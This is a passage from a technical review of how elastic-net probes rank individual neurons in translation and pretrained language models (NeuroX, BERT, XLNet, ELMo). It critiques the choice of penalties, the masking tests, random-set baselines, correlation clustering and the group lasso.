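For example, suppose neurons A, B, C and D have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for verbs, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 for nouns. At p = 50, verbs add A and nouns add D, so A and D rank first. At p = 80, both tags add B, and C ranks last. According to the documentation of NeuroX, the software toolkit that Dalvi and colleagues released with the method, the order of neurons added in the same step is arbitrary.

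Because the algorithm pools all the tags, its top 200 neurons for English parts of speech include neurons for dozens of tags, and there is no reason to expect them to form one group. To study a single tag, Dalvi and colleagues instead took the neurons that make up 25% of that tag's weight mass.

The ranking also depends on the scale of the activations, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them. *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022), which used NeuroX on newer networks, rescaled them to get a better ranking.

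### Choosing the penalties

Dalvi and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ by trying a grid of values on English part-of-speech tagging. Part of the grid is below, with accuracy in per cent:

| | λ₂ = 0 | λ₂ = 10⁻⁵ | λ₂ = 10⁻⁴ | λ₂ = 10⁻³ | λ₂ = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 0 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 93.99 | 93.71 | 91.28 |
| λ₁ = 10⁻⁵ | 93.41 | 93.40 | 93.37 | 93.09 | 90.99 |
| λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ | 90.87 | 90.87 | 90.85 | 90.66 | 89.01 |
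| λ₁ = 10⁻³ | 82.80 | 82.80 | 82.79 | 82.71 | 81.80 |
| λ₁ = 10⁻² | 47.73 | 47.73 | 47.71 | 47.68 | 46.06 |

They selected 10⁻⁵ for both penalties, which lowered accuracy by 0.61 percentage points compared with no penalty, and used these values for every language and task. Accuracy is far more sensitive to λ₁ than to λ₂. Raising λ₁ from 0 to 10⁻³ lowers accuracy by 11 points, while raising λ₂ by the same amount lowers it by 0.3.

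Their stated aim was to balance individual neurons against groups while keeping the probe accurate, but the grid measures only accuracy. At λ₁ = 10⁻⁵, removing the L2 penalty changes the accuracy from 93.40% to 93.41%, so these numbers give no evidence that the penalty had any effect. They could also have made λ₂ 100 times larger and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy. The follow-up, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), used a score to choose the λ values instead of choosing them by eye.

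### Masking and retraining

To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom neurons, set all the others to zero in the test data, and ran the trained probe again. They also trained new probes on the kept neurons alone. For English parts of speech in the translation encoder, where the full probe scored 93.5%, the accuracies were:

| neurons kept | masked, top | masked, bottom | retrained, top | retrained, bottom |
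|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

The dramatic masking result follows partly from the method. Neurons rank at the bottom because the probe gives them small weights, so the probe will do badly when it receives only those neurons, whatever information they carry. Masking therefore mostly confirms that the ranking describes this particular probe.

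Retraining is a better test, because the new probe can find new weights. With 10% of the neurons, the top set beats the bottom set by 8.5 points, which is evidence that the ranking favours informative neurons. But a probe retrained on the bottom 200 neurons still reaches 80.6% accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the network but skewed towards the top neurons, which seems right. They didn't retrain on random neurons, so it isn't clear how much better the top neurons are than ordinary ones. Even with the top 20% of neurons, the probe is slightly less accurate than the lookup, which reaches 91.6% without using any neurons.

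The bottom neurons might do so well because they carry different signals from the top ones, or because many of them are near-copies of the top ones. If they are near-copies, the elastic net has not done what Dalvi and colleagues wanted, since near-copies should rank close together. Measuring correlations between the top and bottom sets would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report any.

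After retraining, the top 10% of neurons outperformed the bottom 10% by an average of 25.5 points across the properties in the language models, compared with 12.8 in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information more widely, but they note that the architectures also differ, since the language models process text in only one direction. If their layers were the same size, each language model also had half as many neurons, so 10% would be 100 neurons instead of 200.

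### Focused and distributed properties

If all 2,000 neurons had equal weights for a tag, it would take 500 of them to make up 25% of the weight mass. In the translation models, nouns, verbs and adjectives needed only several dozen. End-of-sentence marks, English adverbs such as "when" and German postpositions needed fewer than 10, and months of the year needed a couple. Dalvi and colleagues call the properties with few neurons focused and the rest distributed. They found that networks generally spread open word classes, which readily gain new words, over more neurons than closed ones.

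This is plausible, since there are thousands of verbs and only 12 months, but the counts are hard to interpret because they depend on the penalties. If four neurons were identical copies of a month detector, a lasso probe might use just one of them, while a probe with a strong L2 penalty would use all four. Several dozen verb neurons could likewise be near-copies of one another, or they could detect many different kinds of verb. Only near-copies would form the kind of correlated group that the elastic net tends to select together.

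Some individual neurons have a clear function. Nine of the 10 words that most strongly activate neuron 1925 in the English–French model are months (the other is "presidential"). Neuron 1960 responds to "no", "not", "nothing" and "nor", but also to "whether" and "appeal". Neuron 1902 has a strong positive activation on the present-tense verb "supports" and a strong negative activation on the past-tense "misappropriated".

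Dalvi and colleagues also compared the lists of top neurons for different tags. Some neurons appeared for all forms of adjectives, and others only for comparatives or superlatives. Several neurons for specific future-tense forms in the morphology task corresponded to a single future-tense neuron in the part-of-speech task. They take this as a sign that the network organises linguistic properties in a hierarchy. However, an overlap between two lists shows that one neuron is useful for two tags, not that several neurons share a function.

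### Removing neurons from the running translation model

The paper's most striking causal result comes from Cross-model Correlation Analysis, which uses no probe or labels. This method takes several models trained on different data and ranks each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. Setting the top 50 neurons to zero while the model ran lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely machine translations match human ones. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by 0.5 points.

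Removing neurons in the order given by LCA did less damage to translation, though more than removing neurons from the bottom of the cross-model ranking. The semantic ranking did slightly more harm than the part-of-speech ranking. So the neurons that LCA finds have some effect on the translation model, but the comparison is weak because it uses the network's least important neurons instead of a random set. BLEU also measures the whole translation, so a lower score doesn't show that removing the verb neurons damaged verbs in particular. And because the ranking mixes all the tags, the experiment doesn't isolate the neurons for any one property.

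Dalvi and colleagues found more specific evidence in preliminary experiments, where they could control whether the model translated into the present or past tense by changing the values of verb-tense neurons. This is a causal effect on the right property, but they don't say in this paper whether it was produced by the neurons jointly or mainly by one of them.

### An L2 penalty too weak to guarantee groups

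None of these experiments measured whether the selected neurons were correlated with one another, or whether the probe would select them together again if refitted on other sentences. The case that the probe selects correlated neurons as groups therefore rests on the elastic net's mathematical properties. Dalvi and colleagues argue that the elastic net, like ridge, takes groups of highly correlated features into account. This is true when λ₂ is large enough, but λ₂ = 10⁻⁵ is too small to guarantee it.

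Consider two neurons with a correlation of 0.99, and suppose the probe's typical residual for a tag is 0.2. For neurons rescaled to a variance of 1, the logistic bound derived earlier allows their weights for that tag to differ by

(0.2 / 0.00002) × √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 1,400

To guarantee a difference below 0.1, the neurons would need a correlation of 0.99999999995. LSTM activations lie between −1 and 1, so the bound would be smaller without rescaling, but not by enough to matter. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would still be about 140. Making λ₂ 100 times larger would have reduced accuracy only slightly, according to the grid, but the bound for rescaled neurons would still be 14.

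This calculation assumes that the loss is averaged over the training words. If the loss is a sum, as in the paper's formula, the bound is even weaker, by a factor equal to the number of words. The experiments appear to have used an average. In the grid, accuracy fell to 14.30% when λ₁ reached 0.1 and stayed there for larger penalties, presumably because the probe gave every word the same tag. A λ₁ of 0.1 would be negligible compared with a loss summed over 20,000 sentences.

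NeuroX's current code averages as well. It uses the standard cross-entropy loss from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, which by default takes the mean over each batch of words. But the code departs from the paper in another way, because its L2 penalty has a square root:

λ₂ ‖W‖ = λ₂ √(Σ w²)

Here ‖W‖ is the length of all the weights for all the tags taken together. A comment in the code says the square root makes no difference because the strength of the penalty can compensate. That is right in the sense that some squared penalty would lead to the same weights. For a given λ₂, though, the two are not equivalent. The slope of the squared penalty for a weight w is 2λ₂w, and the slope with the square root is λ₂w/‖W‖. If ‖W‖ is 10, the penalty in the code pulls weights together 20 times more weakly. Subtracting the equations for two neurons, as before, now gives

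|wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ (R‖W‖ / λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ))

With the same numbers, the upper bound on the difference between the weights is 2,800 times ‖W‖. Two weights of the same sign can never differ by more than ‖W‖, so the bound adds no constraint, whatever their size.

The code may differ from what Dalvi and colleagues originally ran, since *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes the current toolkit as a redesign of the first version. Which penalty they used hardly matters for selecting groups of correlated neurons, because λ₂ = 10⁻⁵ is too small to produce grouping with either one.

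### Grouping that comes from the optimiser

Gradient descent may still have given near-copies similar weights in these probes, independently of the elastic net. Dalvi and colleagues trained the probe with this method, which repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. For neuron j, the part of the slope that comes from the predictions is the average of xⱼ(p − y). If two neurons are identical, this part is the same for both at every step, so weights that start close together stay close together, even with λ₂ = 0.

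PyTorch initializes the weights of a 2,000-input probe randomly between about −0.022 and 0.022. Under plain gradient descent, the weights of two identical neurons would therefore end up no more than about 0.045 apart. The L2 penalty would do almost nothing to narrow this gap. In its squared form, it closes a fraction 2ηλ₂ of the gap at each step, where η is the step size and λ₂ is the penalty's strength. At NeuroX's default step size of 0.001, ten passes through 500,000 training words in batches of 32 would close about 0.3% of the gap.

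The weights of nearly identical neurons do drift apart during training, but slowly. In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.95, the fully fitted lasso had weights of 0.70 and 0. If we fit the same lasso by gradient descent, starting both weights at zero and using a step size of 0.01, the weights after 100 steps are 0.39 and 0.29, and the loss has fallen 96% of the way to its minimum. The second weight doesn't return to zero until about step 1,180. The sum of the two weights converges 39 times faster than their difference, because shifting weight from one neuron to the other barely changes the predictions.

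This example has no L2 penalty, but at step 100 the two correlated neurons have similar weights, and someone who stopped there might attribute this to an elastic net. The ratio between the weights is 0.75, close to the 0.72 that a fully fitted elastic net gives with λ₂ = 0.5.

NeuroX stops after ten passes through the data by default, and *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* did the same. Both use Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each weight's steps according to its recent slopes. The weights of near-copies have similar slopes, so Adam should also tend to keep them together. An easy way to check how much the penalty adds would be to refit the probe with λ₂ = 0 and compare the two rankings, but Dalvi and colleagues report only the accuracy of such a probe.

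### Ranking by weight splits groups

Gradient descent rarely produces the exact zeros that the L1 penalty gives in theory. Langford, Li and Zhang (2008), in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient*, explain that each update adds two decimal numbers, which very rarely cancel exactly. If a weight is 0.0004 and the update is −0.001, the weight passes zero and becomes −0.0006. They add a step that shrinks each weight towards zero and sets it to zero if it would cross. NeuroX's code has no such step, so its weights should almost never be exactly zero. The documentation of brulee, a statistics package that also trains its models with torch, includes the same warning about its L1 penalty.

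An LCA probe gives nearly every neuron some weight, so the selection depends on where the researcher cuts off the ranking. The grouping effect can therefore lower the rank of correlated neurons by splitting weight among them. Suppose five nearly identical neurons share a total weight of 1.0 for some tag, so that each gets 0.2, and one unrelated neuron has a weight of 0.3. Together the five contribute far more to the prediction, but each ranks below the unrelated neuron, so a researcher who selects only the top neuron will pick the weaker signal.

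The 25% rule does no better here. The total weight mass is 1.3, so the selected neurons must supply 0.325. The lone neuron supplies 0.3, so the algorithm adds an arbitrary member of the five, which is the outcome the elastic net should prevent. A lasso that put the whole weight of 1.0 on one copy would at least rank that copy first. The problem gets worse as groups get larger, since each of 20 near-copies would have a weight of only 0.05.

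The more evenly the probe spreads weight over a group, the harder it is for any member of the group to reach the top of the ranking. The method's only output is a ranked list of neurons, as with every analysis in the original toolkit described by Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2018) in *NeuroX*. The list doesn't show which neurons belong together. The 2023 version of the toolkit can cluster redundant neurons and extract a non-redundant set, and its developers suggest doing this before fitting a probe. This should keep large groups from sinking down the ranking, but it also removes most of the near-copies that the elastic net could have grouped.

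## Smallest sufficient neuron sets in BERT, XLNet and ELMo, 2020

In 2020 Durrani, Sajjad, Dalvi and Belinkov applied LCA to newer and larger models in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. They replaced the hand-picked penalties with an automatic search and asked how few neurons a probe needs to match one that uses every neuron in the network. They found that a few hundred neurons are enough to predict parts of speech, but later experiments showed that many other sets of the same size do nearly as well.

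The four models were ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018; T-ELMo, its transformer version; BERT-base; and XLNet-base, a transformer with the same dimensions as BERT but a different training objective. A neuron here is a hidden-state coordinate, and each probe takes all the layers as input at once. BERT has 13 layers of 768 coordinates, counting the input embeddings as a layer, so it has 9,984 neurons.

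The probes predicted 44 part-of-speech tags, 73 semantic tags, 22 chunk tags (which mark where phrases begin and continue) and 1,272 CCG supertags. A CCG (combinatory categorial grammar) supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, the supertag for "the" means that the word takes a noun and produces a noun phrase.

### An automatic search for the penalties

For each pair of λ₁ and λ₂, the search trains a probe and ranks the neurons by weight, as in 2019. It then measures the probe's accuracy with all the neurons, with only the top 20% (setting the rest to zero) and with only the bottom 20%. The score is

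S = 0.5(A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5(A_unpenalised − A_penalised)

The first part is large when the top neurons do much better than the bottom ones, and the second part subtracts the accuracy lost to the penalties.

For parts of speech in BERT, the chosen probe had an accuracy of 96.04% with all neurons, 90.16% with the top 20% and 16.86% with the bottom 20%. If an unpenalised probe reached 96.5% (an assumed figure), the score would be 0.5 × 73.30 − 0.5 × 0.46 = 36.42. Another pair of penalties that widened the gap between top and bottom by 4 points but lowered all-neuron accuracy by 3 points would score 36.92, so the search would rank it higher.

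This score never rises because correlated neurons were selected together, and it can be higher when they are split up. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, five of which are near-copies that carry the verb signal, and the search keeps the top two. The top two retain all of the verb signal if the penalties put the whole weight on one copy, but at most 40% if the penalties spread it evenly over the five, in which case A_top is likely to fall. This happens only when the cut-off divides a group.

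It is not entirely clear how the search worked. A later paper, *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2022), describes the same masking procedure in its text, but its pseudocode trains new probes on the top and bottom neurons. Training new probes would change the balance of the score, because the gap between top and bottom neurons is usually tens of points after masking and only a few points after retraining.

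These are the penalties that the search selected, with λ₁ first:

| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parts of speech | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 10⁻³, 10⁻³ | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ |
| semantic tags | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 10⁻³, 10⁻³ | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ |
| chunking | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³, 10⁻³ | 10⁻³, 10⁻² |
| CCG | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ |

For parts of speech in BERT, λ₂ is 1,000 times larger than in 2019, which may be enough to matter. Near the fitted weights, the average logistic loss curves like a squared loss multiplied by κ/2, where κ is the average of p(1 − p). A penalty of λ₂ in the logistic probe therefore acts roughly like 2λ₂/κ in the squared-loss example with two neurons. If the typical residual is 0.2 and the probe's probabilities are well calibrated, κ is about 0.04, and λ₂ = 0.01 acts like 0.5, which gave two neurons with a correlation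 of 0.95 fairly similar weights in that example. By the same estimate, the λ₂ for CCG acts like 0.00005, far below the 0.023 needed for the second neuron to get a nonzero weight.

This estimate assumes rescaled neurons, a fully fitted probe and the squared L2 penalty in the paper's formula. If the experiments used the unsquared penalty in the current NeuroX code, and the weights had an L2 norm of 10, the 0.5 would drop to 0.025, barely enough for the second neuron to enter. So the part-of-speech probe for BERT may have grouped correlated neurons and the CCG probe probably didn't, although both came from the same search.

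### Finding the smallest set

Once the search has chosen the penalties, the procedure is simple:

1. Train a probe on all the neurons and record its accuracy.
2. Rank the neurons by weight.
3. Train a new probe on the top 1% alone.
4. Add the next 1% and retrain, until the accuracy is within 0.5 points of the full probe's.

The resulting sets had these sizes:

| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
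| all neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| parts of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

With 400 neurons, 4% of the total, BERT's part-of-speech probe was 95.86% accurate, compared with 96.04% with all neurons. With 1,500 neurons, the CCG probe was slightly more accurate than with all neurons (92.36% compared with 92.16%). The syntax probes needed more neurons than the part-of-speech probes in every model.

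The exact sizes are less reliable than this pattern. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of 2 points, the CCG set for BERT shrank to 698 neurons, with a test accuracy of 91.73%. That is 0.43 points below the full probe, so 698 neurons would also have met the strict limit on the test data, though the procedure may have used other data to decide when to stop. In *Discovering Salient Neurons*, a limit of 1 point gave 499 neurons for parts of speech in BERT, more than the 400 found with the stricter limit.

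These sets are also the smallest only among those taken from the top of one ranking. The procedure tests the top 100 neurons, the top 200 and so on, but it never tests whether it could drop an individual neuron from a set. A smaller sufficient set might exist among the 2⁹⁹⁸⁴ possible combinations of neurons.

Looking for the smallest set also conflicts with looking for correlated groups. A near-copy of a neuron already in the set adds little beyond some noise reduction, so an ideal smallest set would leave most near-copies out, while a correlated group should include them. If the elastic net keeps near-copies together in the ranking, the procedure has to go further down the list to reach neurons that add new information, which makes the "smallest" set larger.

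### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well on parts of speech by recognising words and remembering their usual tags. To measure how easily a probe can do this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "run" might always be a determiner. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

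For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.45 with all neurons to 31.68 with the selected 400. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, so nearly all of the increase came from the control task, where accuracy fell from about 82% to 64%. Durrani and colleagues take this as evidence that the selected neurons reflect linguistic knowledge and that their selection method works.

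The smaller probe is worse at memorising arbitrary tags, as one would expect of any smaller probe. With 44 tags, 400 neurons give it 17,600 weights, compared with 439,296 for the full probe. Showing that the choice of neurons matters would require the selectivity of a probe trained on 400 random neurons, which the paper doesn't report. Hewitt and Liang had already raised the selectivity of a linear probe on ELMo from 26.0 to 33.0 without removing any neurons, by limiting the rank of its weight matrix to 10. Accuracy on the real task dropped by only 0.2 points.

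High selectivity also doesn't rule out a probe that relies mostly on word identity. Real tags are easier to learn from words than random tags are, because similar words tend to share a real tag. In one of Hewitt and Liang's tests, ELMo's word embeddings were passed through an untrained recurrent network, which had learned nothing about context. A linear probe on the network's output still reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6. Selectivity is also measured for the whole probe, so it doesn't show whether the neurons in it are correlated or work together.

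### Random neurons do well too

To check their rankings, Durrani and colleagues repeated the masking test from 2019, keeping 20% of the neurons. This table gives the accuracies for BERT, in per cent:

| | all | top 20% | random 20% | bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parts of speech | 96.04 | 90.16 | 28.45 | 16.86 |
| semantic tags | 92.09 | 84.32 | 64.28 | 59.02 |
| chunking | 95.01 | 89.01 | 75.83 | 66.82 |
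| CCG | 92.16 | 75.13 | 71.11 | 59.13 |

The top neurons outperform random ones by 62 points on parts of speech but by only 4 on CCG. Durrani and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to complex tasks drawing on information that is spread more widely over the network and is therefore redundant.

Differences in the penalties could partly explain why the lead over random neurons varied between tasks. In BERT, λ₁ was 100 times weaker for CCG than for parts of speech, so it did less to concentrate the CCG probe's weight in a few neurons. But the penalties can't be the whole reason, because in T-ELMo the lead fell from 44 points on parts of speech to 18 on semantic tags and 8 on chunking, even though all three tasks had identical penalties. Task complexity isn't a complete explanation either, since in ELMo the lead was 27 points on CCG and only 5 on semantic tags.

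As in 2019, masking understates how well a set of neurons can perform. The top 20% of BERT's neurons scored 75.13% on CCG after masking, but a new probe trained on just the top 15% scored 92.36%.

The 2020 paper didn't retrain probes on random neurons. *Discovering Salient Neurons* did, and the differences nearly disappeared. These are the accuracies for BERT with 5% of the neurons (10% for chunking):

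| | all | top | random | bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parts of speech | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
| semantic tags | 92.11 | 92.18 | 90.01 | 90.00 |
| chunking | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |

The ranking has some value, since the random set made about 44% more errors than the top set on parts of speech. But this advantage nearly disappeared in multilingual BERT, where the top, random and bottom sets scored 94.60%, 94.55% and 94.48% on English parts of speech.

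### A sufficient set is not necessarily a group

If BERT's 9,984 neurons were randomly divided into 20 separate sets of 499, each set would probably predict parts of speech with about 94% accuracy. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad similarly conclude that many subsets carrying the same information coexist in the network. A set found by LCA is therefore one of many sufficient sets, and its sufficiency is not evidence that its neurons belong together.

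This redundancy can arise without near-copies, the kind of neurons an elastic net could group. Suppose a task depends on two independent signals of equal variance, u and v, and a layer has four neurons with activations u, v, u + v and u − v. Any two of them are enough to recover both signals. The first two form one sufficient set and the last two form another, yet the neurons within each set are uncorrelated. BERT probably contains near-copies as well, particularly between adjacent layers, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives. Distinguishing the two kinds of redundancy requires measuring correlations, but neither paper reports any for its selected sets, or how much those sets overlap between repeated runs.

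Further training can also change the amount of redundancy. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned the models on new tasks and ranked their neurons again. After XLNet was fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the accuracy of predicting parts of speech from the bottom 5% of its neurons fell from 91.2% to 10.3%, while accuracy from the top 5% was still 94.7%. In BERT, the same training reduced accuracy from the bottom 5% only slightly, from 94.9% to 94.6%.

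Work on larger models has found similar redundancy. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked all 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama2-7B by how well they indicated a language skill, then trained probes on successive sets of 64. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked sets beat a random baseline. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a lasso probe to find hidden-state coordinates that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in six models. Random sets of neurons also separated the sentences, even at around 10 neurons, though the selected neurons outperformed them most when the sets were smallest.

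*NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects factual errors from feed-forward neurons, used a stricter comparison. It compared each selected set with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons from each layer, so the selected set could not do better just by coming from the right layers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and set size. In a further comparison, they beat it only up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and never for Qwen. Ranking by weight therefore seems most useful when the set has to be very small. The 2020 sets, with 400 to 1,500 neurons, are well above that range.

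Even highly repeatable selection doesn't show that a set is unique, because a probe can select the same set every time if it is slightly better than the others. In Blicharz and Grunwald's study of machine-written text, the L1 probe selected from only 91 to 146 neurons per text generator across all 15 fits, although many other neurons carried the same signal.

### Which layers and which models

Durrani and colleagues also looked at which layers the selected neurons were in. Those for parts of speech and semantic tags were mostly in the lower layers and those for CCG in the upper ones, except in BERT, where they were spread over all the layers. Interjections needed few neurons and plural proper nouns needed many. XLNet used far fewer neurons per tag than the other models, but its part-of-speech set was as large as BERT's, so its tags shared fewer neurons. The penalties were the same for both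 models on this task, so they don't explain the difference.

The layer counts are more doubtful. In 2019, Liu and colleagues probed each layer of T-ELMo separately and found that layer 1 was best for parts of speech, with layers 2 and 3 almost as good. Durrani and colleagues trained a single probe on all the layers, and it selected most of its neurons from the lower layers. They present the clearer result for layer 1 as an advantage of their method. But an L1 penalty would produce the same pattern if the three layers held nearly the same information and layer 1 had a slight edge. In that case, the separate probes may be more accurate in showing that the information is available in all three layers.

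## Methods that form the groups explicitly

An elastic-net probe gives each neuron a weight but doesn't indicate which of the selected neurons belong together. The earlier worked example had two neurons with a correlation of 0.95. If we add a third that is uncorrelated with both and has a correlation of 0.4 with the target, the weights at λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5 are 0.32, 0.23 and 0.20. Neuron 2's weight is closer to neuron 3's than to neuron 1's, even though neurons 1 and 2 are the correlated pair, so a researcher can't identify the pair from the weights alone. To find the groups, the researcher has to examine the activations or use a method that forms groups explicitly.

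### Clustering neurons by correlation

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, grouped the 9,984 hidden-state coordinates of BERT-base, and as many in XLNet-base, without using any labels. They computed the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons over about 44,000 words of text and turned it into a distance:

d = 1 − |ρ|

Because of the absolute value, two neurons that always move in opposite directions also count as close. Every neuron starts in its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, and stops when that average distance exceeds a threshold c. Dalvi and colleagues then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on the neurons that remained. These are the results for BERT:

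| c | average correlation needed to merge | neurons left, parts of speech | accuracy | neurons left, mean of 11 tasks | mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9,984 | 95.7% | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6,841 | 95.4% | 8,072 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,556 | 96.2% | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,215 | 96.4% | 2,800 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 792 | 96.2% | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 443 | 95.6% | 659 | 72.5% |

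The paper's headline result, that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant, comes from the row for c = 0.7. The corresponding 92% for XLNet averages only the four word-level tasks. Both models lose about 85% of their neurons over all 11 tasks and 92% over the word-level tasks, so they are about equally redundant at this threshold.

Neurons that merge at an average correlation of 0.3 are only loosely redundant. The elastic net's grouping effect concerns near-copies, and the row for c = 0.1 is a better guide to how many of those there are. On the part-of-speech data, that threshold removes nearly a third of the neurons, so the choice between lasso and elastic net could matter for a BERT probe.

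The clustering experiment did not compare its selection with random sets of the same size. In later work by Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, a random set of 499 BERT neurons reached 94.1% on parts of speech, while the 443 cluster representatives in this experiment reached 95.6%. The setups differ a little, but spreading the selection over different clusters seems to preserve more information than choosing at random.

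At c = 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. Adjacent layers probably contain many neurons that are near-copies of each other, and a cluster of these would be one signal measured several times rather than several neurons acting together.

### Discarding near-copies or keeping them

Dalvi and colleagues used clustering as one step in building classifiers that need less computation. They first found the lowest layers that were sufficient for a task, then clustered the neurons in those layers and kept one per cluster. They then ranked the remaining neurons with an elastic-net probe and searched for the smallest sufficient set. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, this reduced 9,984 neurons to 2,304 and then to 300, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%.

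The pipeline removes the near-duplicate neurons that the grouping effect is meant to keep. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues' *Exploiting Redundancy in Pre-trained Language Models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, the first version of the study, used a clustering threshold of 0.3 and credited the ridge term with finding neurons that work together on a task. But few pairs with a correlation much above 0.7 would have survived the clustering, and λ₂ was again 10⁻⁵, so there were few highly correlated neurons left to group and almost no ridge penalty to group them. Recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly refits a logistic regression and drops the neurons with the smallest weights, did about as well with sets of the same size (93.9% against 94.0% on parts of speech), though it took longer.

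On BERT's four word-level tasks, the final sets averaged 425 neurons and about 92% accuracy with or without clustering first. The comparison isn't clean, because the pipeline with clustering also used fewer layers. Still, it gives no sign that near-duplicate neurons took up many of the top places in the elastic-net ranking.

Discarding near-copies makes sense for building a fast classifier or a short list of distinct signals to inspect by hand. It is a bad idea before an ablation, because the discarded copies are still active in the model and can compensate for the neuron that the researcher removes.

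Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six feed-forward units in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They measured the effect of ablation by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token predictions don't change. In one experiment they zeroed nearly all the other feed-forward units in those layers and then removed members of the group. Removing all six gave a divergence of 4.56. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with the whole group in place. This was true even of the strongest unit, which could produce most of the effect on its own. A researcher who had kept only that unit to represent the group, and then ablated it, would have concluded that it did nothing.

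However, removing one unit from another group, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An ablation study therefore needs to remove the members one at a time as well as all together.

Shilov and colleagues formed their groups without a probe or labels. For each of 10 million prompts, they took the five units in each layer with the largest product of activation and gradient, which estimates how much a unit affects the model's top prediction. They linked units that appeared together far more often than expected by chance, then used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into communities. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community was both necessary and sufficient for at least one layer's contribution.

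In a smaller comparison, Shilov and colleagues' full method covered 9.9% of prompts, while groups with randomly shuffled members covered 2.9%. When they chose units only by the size of their activations, coverage was 2.5% to 2.7%, no better than shuffling. They didn't test correlation clustering itself, but strong joint activation was evidently a poor guide to which neurons affect the output together.

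### Group lasso

If the groups are already known, a penalty can select or drop each one as a unit. The group lasso, from Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, adds the cost

λ Σ_g √m_g ‖w_g‖

where w_g holds the weights of group g and m_g is the number of neurons in it. Within a group the cost behaves much like ridge and rarely sets a single weight to zero. Across groups it behaves like the lasso, because a whole group's weights can be zero at once.

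In the three-neuron example with groups {1, 2} and {3}, setting λ = 0.2 gives weights of 0.42, 0.27 and 0.30. Raising λ to 1 removes neuron 3 and keeps neurons 1 and 2, the near-copies, with weights of 0.15 and 0.13. An ordinary lasso with the same λ would keep only neuron 1.

The group lasso selects or drops each group as a whole, even when the groups are wrong. With the mistaken groups {1} and {2, 3} and λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.55, 0.16 and 0.28, so neurons 2 and 3 are selected together although they are uncorrelated. Repeated joint selection is one of the four tests of a coherent group, but it provides no evidence here because the penalty guarantees it.

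Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012), in *Correlated variables in regression*, get the groups from the data by clustering the features first. They point out that the elastic net doesn't explicitly use the correlations among features, and they would rather include some irrelevant features than miss relevant ones. They offer two ways to select whole clusters:

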